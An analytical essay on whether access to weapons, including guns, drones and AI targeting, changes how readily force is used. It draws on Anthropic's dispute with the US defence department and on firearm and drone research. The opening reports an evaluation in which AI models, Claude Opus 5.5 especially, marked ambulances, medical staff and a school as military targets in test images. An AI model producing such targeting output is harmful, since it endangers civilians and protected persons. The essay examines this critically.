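Testers can learn a lot about a system's behaviour without an explanation of how it works. In November 2026 the evaluation firm Vals AI published a test in which it asked general-purpose AI models to mark military targets in computer-generated battlefield scenes and real satellite photographs. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests about the battlefield scenes, and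 in some of those responses it marked ambulances and medical staff. One set of satellite photographs showed a school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did.

People could see that difference without understanding how the models work internally. The results also show how quickly knowledge from such tests goes out of date. Opus 5.5 marked a target in 92% of its responses to satellite photographs, while Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, did so in 6%. But the models only drew boxes on pictures, and the test could not show whether anyone will build them into a weapon or who would use it.

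### Layers of oversight

No single person is likely to have all this knowledge. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2021), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divide oversight into three layers. The technical layer covers the machine, and the socio-technical layer covers the people who work with it, such as the commander and her crew, and the procedures they follow. The governance layer covers the institutions that oversee them, such as a ministry or a parliament. Their main claim is that people can answer for what an autonomous weapon does only if all three layers have mechanisms of control.

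When they applied this scheme to the control instruments that the Dutch military already uses, they found two gaps and suggested designing a new mechanism for each layer. In a related paper on military surveillance drones, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum found plenty of research on governance and on who should be accountable, but few methods for putting accountability into practice in the socio-technical layer. Their method uses only what people can observe before and after a flight, so inspectors do not have to understand the drone's inner workings.

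The quarry launch, where the engineers knew about bulldozers and the soldiers did not, is a good example of a failure between the technical and socio-technical layers. The scheme is less helpful with the thousand night missions, as are Roff and Moyes's three levels of control, because a parliament could receive a full account of every mission and never ask whether the country would have fought less without the munition.

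### The Collingridge dilemma

The minister might object that she cannot make the comparison when she needs it. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

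The minister can cancel the munition for the price of one contract while it is still a prototype, before she knows how commanders will use it. Ten years later she may know exactly how they use it, but by then factories depend on it, the army has disbanded some of its artillery, and rival states have their own versions. If this problem were unavoidable, it would be unreasonable to demand that governments control the choices a weapon makes available, because they could never do so in time.

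Still, ignoring effects that are hard to foresee means assuming they are zero, which is also a guess and often a worse one. There are also ways to learn about them earlier or make later changes easier.

One option is to release the weapon in stages. Suppose the minister gives the munition to a single brigade, which flies 50 missions. If the expected number of wrongful attacks per mission is 0.01, as the engineers estimate, there is about a 61% chance that the brigade will make none. If the true figure is twice as high, the chance is still 37%, so a trial without wrongful attacks would do little to show which figure is right. The ministry would learn more about how often commanders launch. If it expected 10 missions and the brigade flew 50, it would know within months that commanders were using the weapon five times as often as expected. But a trial cannot show how rivals would respond to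 a full purchase, and news of the trial may be enough to start them arming.

Monitoring the weapon after it enters service can detect slower changes, such as officers coming to regard an attack as the normal response. This requires honest records of both launches and occasions when commanders considered launching but decided to wait. Armies have less reason to keep the second kind. Monitoring also addresses only half of the dilemma, since it lets the minister see what is happening but doesn't make it any easier to stop.

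Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct if they turn out to be mistaken. The minister could buy munitions in small batches, let the authority to use them lapse unless parliament renews it, and keep the artillery crews in training. This costs money, but it would give a later government a real choice. These measures work much less well beyond her own army, because she cannot recall munitions that an ally has bought or a militia has captured, or make a rival forget how to build them. Those users did nearly all the harm in the table above. So the dilemma is a reason to be stricter about exporting a new weapon than about trying it out at home.

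### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department is a recent case of a supplier holding back a technology. The company had supplied its AI model Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it must make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two refusals rested on different kinds of knowledge.

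Anthropic's chief executive publicly defended both refusals on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the administration's name for the defence department. We can tell whether each refusal rested on reliability or on effects on society by asking whether the objection would remain if Claude never made a mistake.

Most of the objection to autonomous weapons would disappear if the AI were reliable enough. Amodei wrote that weapons which take people out of the loop entirely may prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to help the department improve these systems' reliability, and said it had not accepted. He also wrote that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist, which better software alone would not provide. An essay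 he had published in January went further and expressed a fear about society. By the court's account, it called for "bright red lines" on both autonomous weapons and surveillance to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". In the negotiations, however, the refusal rested mainly on reliability.

The objection to surveillance would remain even with a flawless model, and might be stronger. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically assemble them into a picture of anybody's life, on a huge scale. This argument is about what AI makes possible, since the records were already for sale but were harder to combine. Anthropic also had a concern about reliability, and told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user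 intended.

Anthropic was in a good position to judge how reliable its models were. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding how these particular models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. Anthropic has no comparable expertise in what surveillance does to a democracy. The department could reasonably say that elected officials should judge such effects, and that "all lawful uses" leaves the judgement to the law. Amodei's answer was that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible, much the same problem Collingridge described. This is a good reason for Congress to act, but whether it gives a supplier any special authority in the meantime is less clear. A supplier does not need special authority, though, to decline to sell something it believes will do harm.

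Anthropic's restrictions would also have been a weak form of control even if the department had accepted them. They were purely contractual, and the court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The department itself would have had to do any monitoring.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had no statutory basis for the designation. It added that the defence department was free to choose another supplier.

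On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation under a different statute by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as "manipulating" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On this reading, it makes no legal difference whether a refusal is based on concerns about reliability or about effects on society.

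Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling could extend a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the full court had not yet decided, and Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

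Meanwhile, the department may continue removing Claude from its systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department ordered its staff in March to finish within 180 days, and that in September it expected to have moved all its classified work to other models by October. Replacing one supplier was therefore expected to take about seven months, even though the department was not giving up AI.

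Whether Anthropic's refusals changed what the department can do depends largely on other suppliers. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many to choose from and that none had raised these concerns. But OpenAI said in July that its defence contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If other companies keep similar limits, the department will have fewer options than Hegseth suggested, at least until it finds a supplier that will sell without those limits or builds its own models.

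## What guns show about available means

Someone who aims and fires a pistol has all the control called for in the debate on autonomous weapons. They choose the target, know roughly what the bullet will do, can hold back until the last moment, and can be held responsible for the result. So if having a gun still changes how many people die, a lack of control over the gun can't be the reason.

Guns could increase deaths by making an attack deadlier or more likely to happen. Researchers have much better evidence that guns make attacks deadlier.

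### Whether a gun makes an attack deadlier

In the United States, about one in six people shot in criminal assaults die. One explanation is that whether a victim dies depends on the attacker's intention. On this view, attackers determined to kill choose powerful guns and keep firing, while others only want to injure or frighten. If so, few lives would be saved if attackers had less powerful guns, because those determined to kill would find another way.

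Franklin Zimring challenged this explanation in 1972. He compared fatal and non-fatal shootings and found that the circumstances, attackers and victims were much alike. Many survivors would have died if the bullet had taken a slightly different path. But death was more likely with larger-calibre guns, which fire wider bullets. Zimring concluded that luck plays a large part in who dies and that the gun's power affects the chance of death, an effect he called "instrumentality".

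Braga and Cook (2018) repeated the comparison with better data in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*. They used police files on Boston shootings from 2010 to 2014, covering 220 people who died and a random sample of 291 who survived. The police had identified the calibre in 367 of these cases.

| Calibre | Survived | Died | Odds of death relative to small calibre, adjusted |
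|---|---|---|---|
| Small (.22, .25, .32) | 38 | 23 | 1 |
| Medium (.38, .380, 9 mm) | 113 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Large (mostly .357 magnum, .40, .45) | 33 | 60 | 4.5 |

Half the people in the table died, which overstates the death rate because the sample includes nearly all the homicides but fewer than a third of the survivors. Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so 4.5 times the odds does not mean 4.5 times the risk. For example, if 12% of people hit by small-calibre bullets died, about 38% of those hit by large-calibre bullets would die.

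The adjusted figures allow for the victim's sex, race, age and criminal record, the neighbourhood, and whether the shooting happened indoors. The raw counts give smaller ratios of about 1.5 and 3, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted large-calibre ratio runs from 2.4 to 8.7. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. Braga and Cook estimate that Boston would have had 39.5% fewer gun homicides if attackers had used small-calibre guns in the same shootings.

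If attackers with large-calibre guns were more determined to kill, we would expect them to have fired more shots or hit the head more often. People who died had more wounds on average than people who survived, but calibre was unrelated to the number of shots, the number and location of wounds, or the motive. Braga and Cook therefore treat calibre almost as if it had been assigned at random. They accept that they may have missed some difference in determination or skill, and their data come from one city.

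Everyone in the study's sample had been shot by an attacker who had already chosen a gun. Because the study doesn't compare attackers who chose guns with attackers who didn't, it is a good answer to the objection that killers choose guns. For the same reason, it can't show whether any of these attackers would have attacked without a gun.

The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm mocked the study for reaching the "shocking conclusion" that larger calibres are deadlier (NRA-ILA, 2018). But if that is obvious, it is also obvious that who dies does not depend only on the attacker's intention.

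### Whether a gun makes an attack likelier

Much of the research on whether guns lead people to act concerns suicide, the most common kind of gun death in the United States. Suicide is an imperfect model for attacks on other people, but it raises the same question about available means. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) reported that many studies linked the availability of guns to the share of suicides that involved a gun. A central question for policy was whether availability also changed the overall risk of suicide.

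Studdert and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun ownership and suicide in California*, used voter rolls, gun dealers' records and death records to follow 26.3 million adults who had no record of owning a handgun. Over twelve years, 676,425 of them acquired one. The table gives suicides per 100,000 people per year, before any adjustment.

| | Men with handguns | Men without | Women with handguns | Women without |
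|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gun | 44.0 | 6.0 | 35.2 | 0.9 |
| By other means | 5.7 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| All | 49.6 | 14.8 | 39.7 | 5.2 |

Studdert and colleagues found that men who owned handguns died by suicide at 3.3 times the rate of men who didn't, after adjusting for age, race, neighbourhood and ownership of rifles or shotguns. Women who owned handguns died by suicide at 7.2 times the rate of women who didn't.

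Some people buy a gun because they already intend to die. In California, where buyers must wait ten days to collect a handgun, one new owner died by gun suicide during the wait, and 172 did so in the following twenty days. But 52% of the owners' gun suicides came more than a year after they first acquired a handgun, when an intention formed before the purchase is a less plausible explanation.

Owners might also differ from other people in ways the records did not show. Studdert and colleagues checked this by looking at causes of death that guns cannot affect. If owners drank or smoked more, for instance, they should have died more often of alcoholic liver disease or lung cancer, but they did not. Owners did die more often of endocarditis, a heart infection more common among people who inject drugs, but the difference could have been due to chance. To explain the whole result, a hidden factor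 would have to make suicide about six times as likely and also be about six times as common among owners.

Israeli conscripts provide a stronger answer to the same objection, because they did not choose to have a gun. Israel drafts its citizens at 18, and many conscripts used to take their weapons home on weekend leave. Guns accounted for about 90% of suicides in the army between 2003 and 2005, according to Means Matter's *Other Lethal Means Reduction Studies Bibliography*. In 2006 the army ordered soldiers to leave their weapons on base when they went home for the weekend. Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues found in *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy* (2010) that the suicide rate then fell by 40%. Most of the fall was in gun suicides at weekends, and the weekday rate did not change significantly.

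The army changed the availability of guns for everyone, so the fall cannot be due to suicidal soldiers having chosen guns. The total would also not have fallen so far if soldiers had simply used other means or waited until Monday. But the army also adopted a wider prevention programme that placed mental health officers in units and encouraged soldiers to seek help. In *An effective suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Forces*, Shelef and Tatsa-Laur report a 57% fall after the programme as a whole. Better care should have helped on weekdays too, so the concentration of the fall at weekends suggests that the weapons rule mattered, though comparing one army before and after a change can't fully separate the rule's effect from that of better care.

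Switzerland offers a similar test with comparison groups. An army reform in 2003 and 2004 halved the number of soldiers, who kept their guns at home. *Change in Suicide Rates in Switzerland Before and After Firearm Restriction* compared men aged 18 to 43, whom the reform affected, with women and older men. Psychiatric News (2013) reports that suicide rates in the comparison groups did not change significantly. Railway suicides rose slightly, but the researchers found no significant increase in the use of other means. The reform was not meant to prevent suicide, so the army had not timed it to follow a year with unusually many suicides.

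All these studies count deaths, so it is hard to say whether guns lead to more attempts. About 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (2025), whereas most attempts overall are not. In an example where every figure except that 90% is invented, 200 in every 100,000 men attempt suicide each year and 15 die. If a gun at home led 40 of the 200 to use it, about 36 of them would die, along with about 12 of the other 160. Deaths would rise from 15 to 48 without any additional attempts, which is roughly the difference between men without and with handguns in California.

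There is therefore good evidence that having a gun makes a death more likely, but much weaker evidence that it makes people more likely to attempt violence. Even if the number of attempts stays the same, adding a gun to someone's options can change which act they carry out, and so how many people survive.

### Other means, and guns for defence

People who can't get a gun may use something else. When the research organisation RAND surveyed experts on gun policy, those who favoured permissive laws typically thought that 90% of the gun homicides a policy prevented would happen anyway by other means, while those who favoured restrictive laws typically thought 20% would. Evaluations of American state laws are closer to the restrictive group's view, since total homicides have on average changed by almost the same number as gun homicides.

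Studdert and colleagues' figures suggest that few suicides by gun replace suicides by other means. Men with handguns had 38 more gun suicides per 100,000 a year than men without them, and about 3 fewer suicides by other means. Even if substitution explained all of that reduction, it would offset less than a tenth of the additional gun suicides. Women with handguns did not have a lower rate of suicide by other means than women without them.

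Waiting periods also test whether availability matters, because they delay a purchase without making the gun less deadly. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports that Arnold and Priestley (2025) found they reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%. Guns account for about half of American suicides, so if nobody switched to another method, a 5% fall would reduce the total by a little over 2.5%. The estimates are therefore consistent with some people switching, but not most. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, as we would expect if availability matters. A working paper by Hadah estimates a larger fall in gun suicides, 12%, and finds no evidence that people turned to other means.

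The evidence on homicide is more mixed. One study found no consistent evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides (reported in Medical Xpress, 2018), although other researchers have estimated a substantial fall. If waiting periods work mainly by giving people time to change their minds, they should do less to stop killings planned well in advance.

Guns may also prevent deaths, and none of these studies counts attacks that armed victims stopped or that attackers avoided for fear of an armed victim. According to RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science*, 72% of American gun owners give protection as a major reason for owning a gun, but few rigorous studies have examined how gun laws affect people's ability to defend themselves. Handgun owners in California had a death rate from all causes about 20% below that of other people, largely because they had lower rates of common chronic diseases such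 as cancer and heart disease. Studdert and colleagues therefore warn against reading the difference as a protective effect. Gun buyers also tend to be wealthier, and they have to be well enough to visit a dealer.

Stand-your-ground laws, which give more legal protection to people who use lethal force in public, provide some indirect evidence about armed defence. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reports that RAND's latest review finds good evidence linking these laws to more homicides. The laws make shooting less legally risky for people who already have a gun, so in Illies and Meijers's terms they make an existing option more attractive. The finding counts against the idea that making armed defence easier always saves lives, but it doesn't measure how many attacks armed people prevent.

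### What the recent reviews support

The fifth edition of RAND's review of American gun policies (RAND, January 2026) covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies, up from 67 studies in the first edition. RAND is now more confident that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides. It had already given its highest rating, "supportive", to the finding that laws on keeping guns away from children reduce injuries and deaths among children (*Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows*, RAND, 2023).

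Even that finding is disputed. MacAllister, Miller and Swanson, in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide* (2025), conclude that these laws may have prevented fewer adolescent suicides than earlier studies suggested. They accept that reducing access to guns can prevent suicides, but think the laws may not have done enough to get adults to lock their guns away.

The effects of most other gun policies on most outcomes remain uncertain. Few got a rating above "inconclusive" in RAND's previous edition, according to The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence. This is weaker evidence against the importance of availability than it may seem. A new permit law changes little for people who already own guns, so its effect on deaths may be too small to detect even if owning a gun makes a large difference. Researchers also lack basic data, because no agency has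 regularly measured gun ownership by state in the past two decades.

Reviewers disagree about how strongly the research on gun ownership itself supports a causal conclusion. The 2025 review of suicide policies finds strong evidence that a gun at home raises the risk of suicide. *The Relationship Between Firearm Availability and Suicide*, a RAND essay first published in 2018, says that research cannot yet rule out some other explanations, but that policymakers could reasonably assume guns raise the risk. The California study, which appeared after the essay was first published, makes several of those explanations less likely.

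### From guns to weapons of war

The finding about calibre applies fairly directly to weapons of war, since two commanders with the same intention can cause different numbers of deaths because they have different weapons. But while someone who can't get a gun will often use something less deadly, a commander without the anti-tank munition may resort to something deadlier, such as shelling a village.

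The evidence about suicide applies less well to commanders. People in a crisis may act alone and within minutes, and a locked cabinet or a ten-day wait can save them by delaying them until the crisis passes. A commander usually has orders to follow, staff to consult and a legal adviser who can object. These procedures slow decisions much as a waiting period does, though less so if officers value the munition for letting them attack at once.

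The availability of a weapon can still matter when its users deliberate. An army that carefully compares the expense and risk of its options may respond more consistently to a cheap and safe way of attacking than a person acting on impulse. We can't tell from the research on guns how large this effect is in armies, or whether it exists. But the research does show that we can't conclude that having a weapon makes no difference just because its users fully control it.

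The objection that people choose guns because of what they already intend is also harder to answer for states, because governments tend to buy weapons for wars they expect to fight. There are too few states to repeat a study that followed millions of people for twelve years, and rivals respond to a state's purchases, which has no parallel in the research on suicide. The nearest equivalent of the Israeli weekend rule would be an order withdrawing the munition from some brigades, regardless of how they had been fighting. Researchers would then have to compare all the attacks each brigade made, including those with artillery and aircraft.

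## What drones show about the decision to use force

Remotely piloted drones are a closer test than guns, because states use them to fight and a person still fires every shot. If states use force more readily once they have drones, control over each attack doesn't limit how many attacks they make. Some newer drones can complete an attack without a pilot, but this test doesn't depend on them.

### Why ease might matter

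The political philosopher Michael Walzer sees nothing wrong with the drone in itself. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* (Walzer, 2016), he compares it to a sniper's rifle because both allow a state to kill a particular enemy. He applies the same rules to both. The attackers must know enough about the target, and they must not kill civilians out of proportion to the target's military value.

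Walzer worries that drones make killing easy, because nobody has to move armed men through difficult country and no funerals follow at home. About 170 people maintain the drones and launch them from bases fairly near the targets, but Walzer knows of no attacks on these people. This ease could lead a government to kill more often under the same rules. He fears that it will also relax the rules so that it can use drones more.

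Walzer's main example comes from a 2012 New York Times report that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants. Suppose a militant leader is standing near six men nobody knows anything about. If officials count the six as civilians, killing them all may be disproportionate. If they count them as combatants, their deaths don't enter the proportionality calculation, and a strike that the rules would have forbidden becomes acceptable. He accepts that the administration may have dropped this practice after the report.

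The counting method also affects the evidence. In July 2016 the US government reported that 473 strikes outside conventional war zones had killed between 64 and 116 civilians and between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants. The higher civilian figure and the lower combatant figure put the civilian share of deaths at just under 5%. But if one in ten of the people counted as combatants was a civilian, the share would be about 14%. The government said it relied on evidence that people had joined an enemy group, but as Walzer notes, it did not specify how reliable that evidence had to be. So the figures we would use to check whether the rules had become laxer depend partly on those same rules.

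When force is easier to use, states may also count more people as enemies. American officials tried to add Afghan drug dealers to their target list because the Taliban profited from the trade, and NATO allies apparently stopped them. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* also argues that access to drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states, which then promoted new readings of legal terms such as "imminence".

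It is hard to tell how much of this the drones caused. The United States was hunting people it held responsible for terrorist attacks, and it might have relaxed its rules for commandos too. President Obama also tightened the rules, at least on paper, although Walzer had predicted in an earlier essay, Dissent's *Targeted Killing and Drone Warfare*, that the criteria would probably be "steadily relaxed". In 2014 Obama said he would allow strikes only with near certainty of no civilian casualties, and strikes on groups of merely suspicious people seem to have fallen sharply after his new rules. Walzer doubts that officials understood "near certainty" as other people would.

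Kaag and Kreps describe the temptation to use force as a "moral hazard", according to a review of their book *Drone Warfare*. Economists use this term when people take more risks because they don't bear the consequences, like a driver who parks carelessly because his insurer will pay for a theft. A government with drones doesn't risk its own pilots, but people near the target are still in danger. Kaag and Kreps also see some hope in the pilot's distance from the target, because a pilot who isn't fighting for his life has more room to think about whether a strike is right.

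Good Authority, a political science site, says nobody can prove that drones lower the threshold for conflict, but it finds circumstantial evidence that they do. Between 2011 and 2013, American officials said they preferred capturing terrorists to killing them. In those years US forces tried to capture high-profile terrorists three times and carried out 200 drone strikes, which killed an estimated 1,000 people, 86 of them civilians. Moral hazard could explain this pattern, but so could most of the targets being in places no capture team could reach. The totals don't show how many strikes replaced a raid and how many were made where the US would otherwise have done nothing.

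More systematic evidence shows that political risk affects which weapons leaders choose. Chavez and Gannon (2023) studied American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use higher-tech means of force. They argue that politically vulnerable leaders want to avoid risks and keep more control over how an operation looks. The moral hazard argument depends on leaders caring about these things. But a list of operations that took place can't show which ones a president would have called off if sending troops had been the only option.

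### Strawser's reply

The philosopher Bradley Strawser thinks that states with drones often have a duty to use them. Under his "principle of unnecessary risk", which Walsh and Schulzke (2015) summarise in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, armed forces must not expose their people to avoidable danger. He therefore thinks it is wrong to send a piloted aircraft on a justified mission if a drone can do the job just as well.

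According to *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria* (Ord, 2014), Strawser also says that if the threshold argument condemned drones, it would condemn all other military technology. Body armour and better field hospitals, for example, make war less deadly for the side that has them, just as drones do. Strawser seems prepared to accept that conclusion at one point, but elsewhere he treats it as a reason to reject the argument.

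David Cortright, who had raised the threshold objection, says he does not object to keeping soldiers safe. In *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012), he says his concern is that drones may weaken moral and political restraints on going to war at all. This seems a fair answer, because Strawser's principle is about how a state should carry out a task that is already justified, and Cortright is asking which tasks the state will take on.

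An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose a government is considering ten operations, the first worth 1 unit to it, the second 2, and so on up to 10. It launches any operation worth more than the losses to its own side, which are 6 units with crewed aircraft and 2 with drones. Each operation also does 4 units of harm to foreign civilians, which the government ignores.

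| | Operations | Value | Cost to own side | Harm to civilians | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 4 | 34 | 24 | 16 | −6 |
| Drones, government chooses freely | 8 | 52 | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| Drones, four most valuable operations only | 4 | 34 | 8 | 16 | 10 |

Drones double the number of operations and the harm to civilians. The overall result is still better than with crewed aircraft, because the government saves 16 units on the four operations it would have launched anyway. But the four additional operations do more harm than good, so the best result comes from using drones while being as selective as before. If each operation did 7 units of harm to civilians, drones would make the overall result worse unless something restrained the government.

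So we can protect soldiers and still worry about the threshold for using force, if something other than danger to soldiers restrains the government. Walzer proposes that people inside the government but independent of the president and the CIA should regularly review targeting decisions, and that citizens should debate the criteria. Ord discusses conscription, which makes war a greater burden on voters and on politicians' own children. Strawser would probably object to this, because conscription restrains governments by putting more people in danger.

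Ord accepts that the argument about drones also applies to many other technologies. Ambulances and blood transfusions have saved many soldiers, and they have probably also led countries to enter more wars. He doesn't think this refutes the argument, but it makes him worry that people look for hidden harms only in technologies that already seem sinister. He is right that a harm still matters when other technologies share it, but the argument's wide reach makes it harder to single out drones.

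He also points out that a new weapon may reduce losses in war only until the other side has it too. Field medicine reduces them even when everyone has it.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan said in a live chat hosted by The New Yorker that making it easier to go to war can be good when the war is a justified humanitarian intervention. In the example above, stopping a massacre abroad might be worth only 3 units to the government but far more to the people it saves. Beauchamp and Savulescu, whose argument Walsh and Schulzke also summarise, add that forces with no casualties to fear can show more restraint towards civilians.

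We can judge that force has become "too easy" to use without knowing the right amount of it, which nobody can state. It is enough to see that a government is ignoring some of the harm that war does. A government that bears none of the harm it does to others will probably use too much force, unless something else makes it use too little. This often happens with humanitarian interventions, since the people who would benefit have no vote in the country that might help them.

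### Whether drones make people readier to attack

Walsh and Schulzke tested the threshold argument on the American public in 2015. They recruited more than 3,000 people through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and gave each a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. Each story described a drone strike, an air strike by piloted aircraft or an attack by ground troops, with one of four goals: fighting terrorists, stopping mass killings, restraining a hostile state or protecting a government from its internal enemies. About 300 people read each of the twelve stories.

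People were more willing to support drone strikes than ground attacks, whatever the goal. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the goal was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small, about the size of the gap between men's and women's support for an attack. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip opinion when the public is almost evenly divided, but would not make an unpopular war popular.

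Even this modest effect may not be due entirely to the drones themselves. Governments may choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so people who read about drones and people who read about troops may imagine different wars. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated and extended the study in three new experiments. In these, the stories led readers to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops, and support for drone strikes and ground attacks no longer differed.

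This correction comes from Walsh, who worked on both studies, and it considerably weakens the claim that the public is more willing to support a war when drones will fight it. It weakens the claim about leaders less. Both studies measured opinion about attacks that had not happened yet, but a president may be more afraid of how voters will react once soldiers have died. If using drones avoids those deaths, the president may feel freer to attack even if public opinion beforehand is the same.

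There is less research on leaders. Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, analysed the language Presidents Bush and Obama used from 2001 to 2013, during the Afghanistan war, to measure how willing each was to take risks. They found that the two interpreted the risks of crewed and uncrewed weapons differently. This suggests that having drones may tempt some presidents more than others to use force. But the study examined only the words of two presidents, so it can't show what either would have done without drones.

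Soldiers may be reluctant to rely on drones too. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), Macdonald and Schneider reported that American troops who might need air support saw drones as "riskier and less trustworthy" than crewed aircraft. A reply in War on the Rocks cited a unit commander who described endless demand for drones in the battle for Raqqa, Syria. It also objected that none of the interviewees quoted had mentioned actual experience with drones.

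In another reply, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018) explains why the troops might have been right. Drone pilots see clear video of a small area but lack the wider view that helps a pilot in a cockpit avoid hitting friendly troops. CNAS thinks better drones can solve this problem. Until they do, an officer with soldiers near the target must choose between endangering a pilot and endangering those soldiers. Drones are therefore probably most tempting where no friendly troops are nearby, as was often the case in the targeted killings that worry Walzer.

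### When someone shoots the drone down

Drones may also make crises less dangerous. In 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes both incidents and argues that states respond with more restraint to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, because nobody on their side has died.

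Lin-Greenberg tested this in seven wargames with 28 players, all of whom had military experience. The players formed teams of three to five, and each team had half an hour to plan a response after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a crewed plane, and all four people on board died. The scenario was otherwise the same, and he assigned the players at random.

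All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. Several players on these teams still worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, and one team threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again.

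There were only seven games, but every team that lost a crewed aircraft called for strikes and no team that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have called for strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance of all three being assigned to the crewed group was 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured rather than killed. The players and officers were advising on a response, and a president might weigh public opinion more heavily than they did.

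Restraint after losing a drone may encourage the other side to shoot drones down. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame, and CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* found the same pattern in a 2016 survey experiment. CNAS surveyed 259 members of the public in the United States, 263 in India, and 656 people with some expertise, nearly half of whom had served in the military. Each person considered a territorial dispute that involved either drones or crewed aircraft.

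All three groups were more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft into the disputed area. Among the American public, 72% would approve of shooting down an enemy drone, compared with 45% for a crewed aircraft. If their own side had lost a drone, 23% would approve of shooting down the enemy's next aircraft, compared with 64% if it had lost a crewed aircraft. Indian respondents showed the same pattern on both questions, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

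So drones may lead to more flights into dangerous places and more shoot-downs, but fewer shoot-downs that lead to something worse. We can get a rough sense of how these effects balance by treating the American percentages as if they were the chances that a state would act:

Chance that a flight leads to escalation = chance of a shoot-down × chance of retaliation

For a drone this is 0.72 × 0.23, or about 17%, and for a crewed aircraft it is 0.45 × 0.64, or about 29%. Drones would therefore cause more escalation overall only if the state flew more than about 1.7 times as many missions with them. As with the anti-tank munition, the total depends on whether use grows faster than the risk per use falls. The percentages are opinions from an online sample, so the figure of 1.7 is not reliable, but the experiments on first use and on escalation do not contradict each other.

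These experiments also leave out the people whom drones attack. The aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's games carried no weapons, and his players stayed calm because Katunia had destroyed only a machine. A state or group that loses people to an armed drone has no such reason for restraint, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it will respond more mildly because the pilot was far away.

### What drones replace

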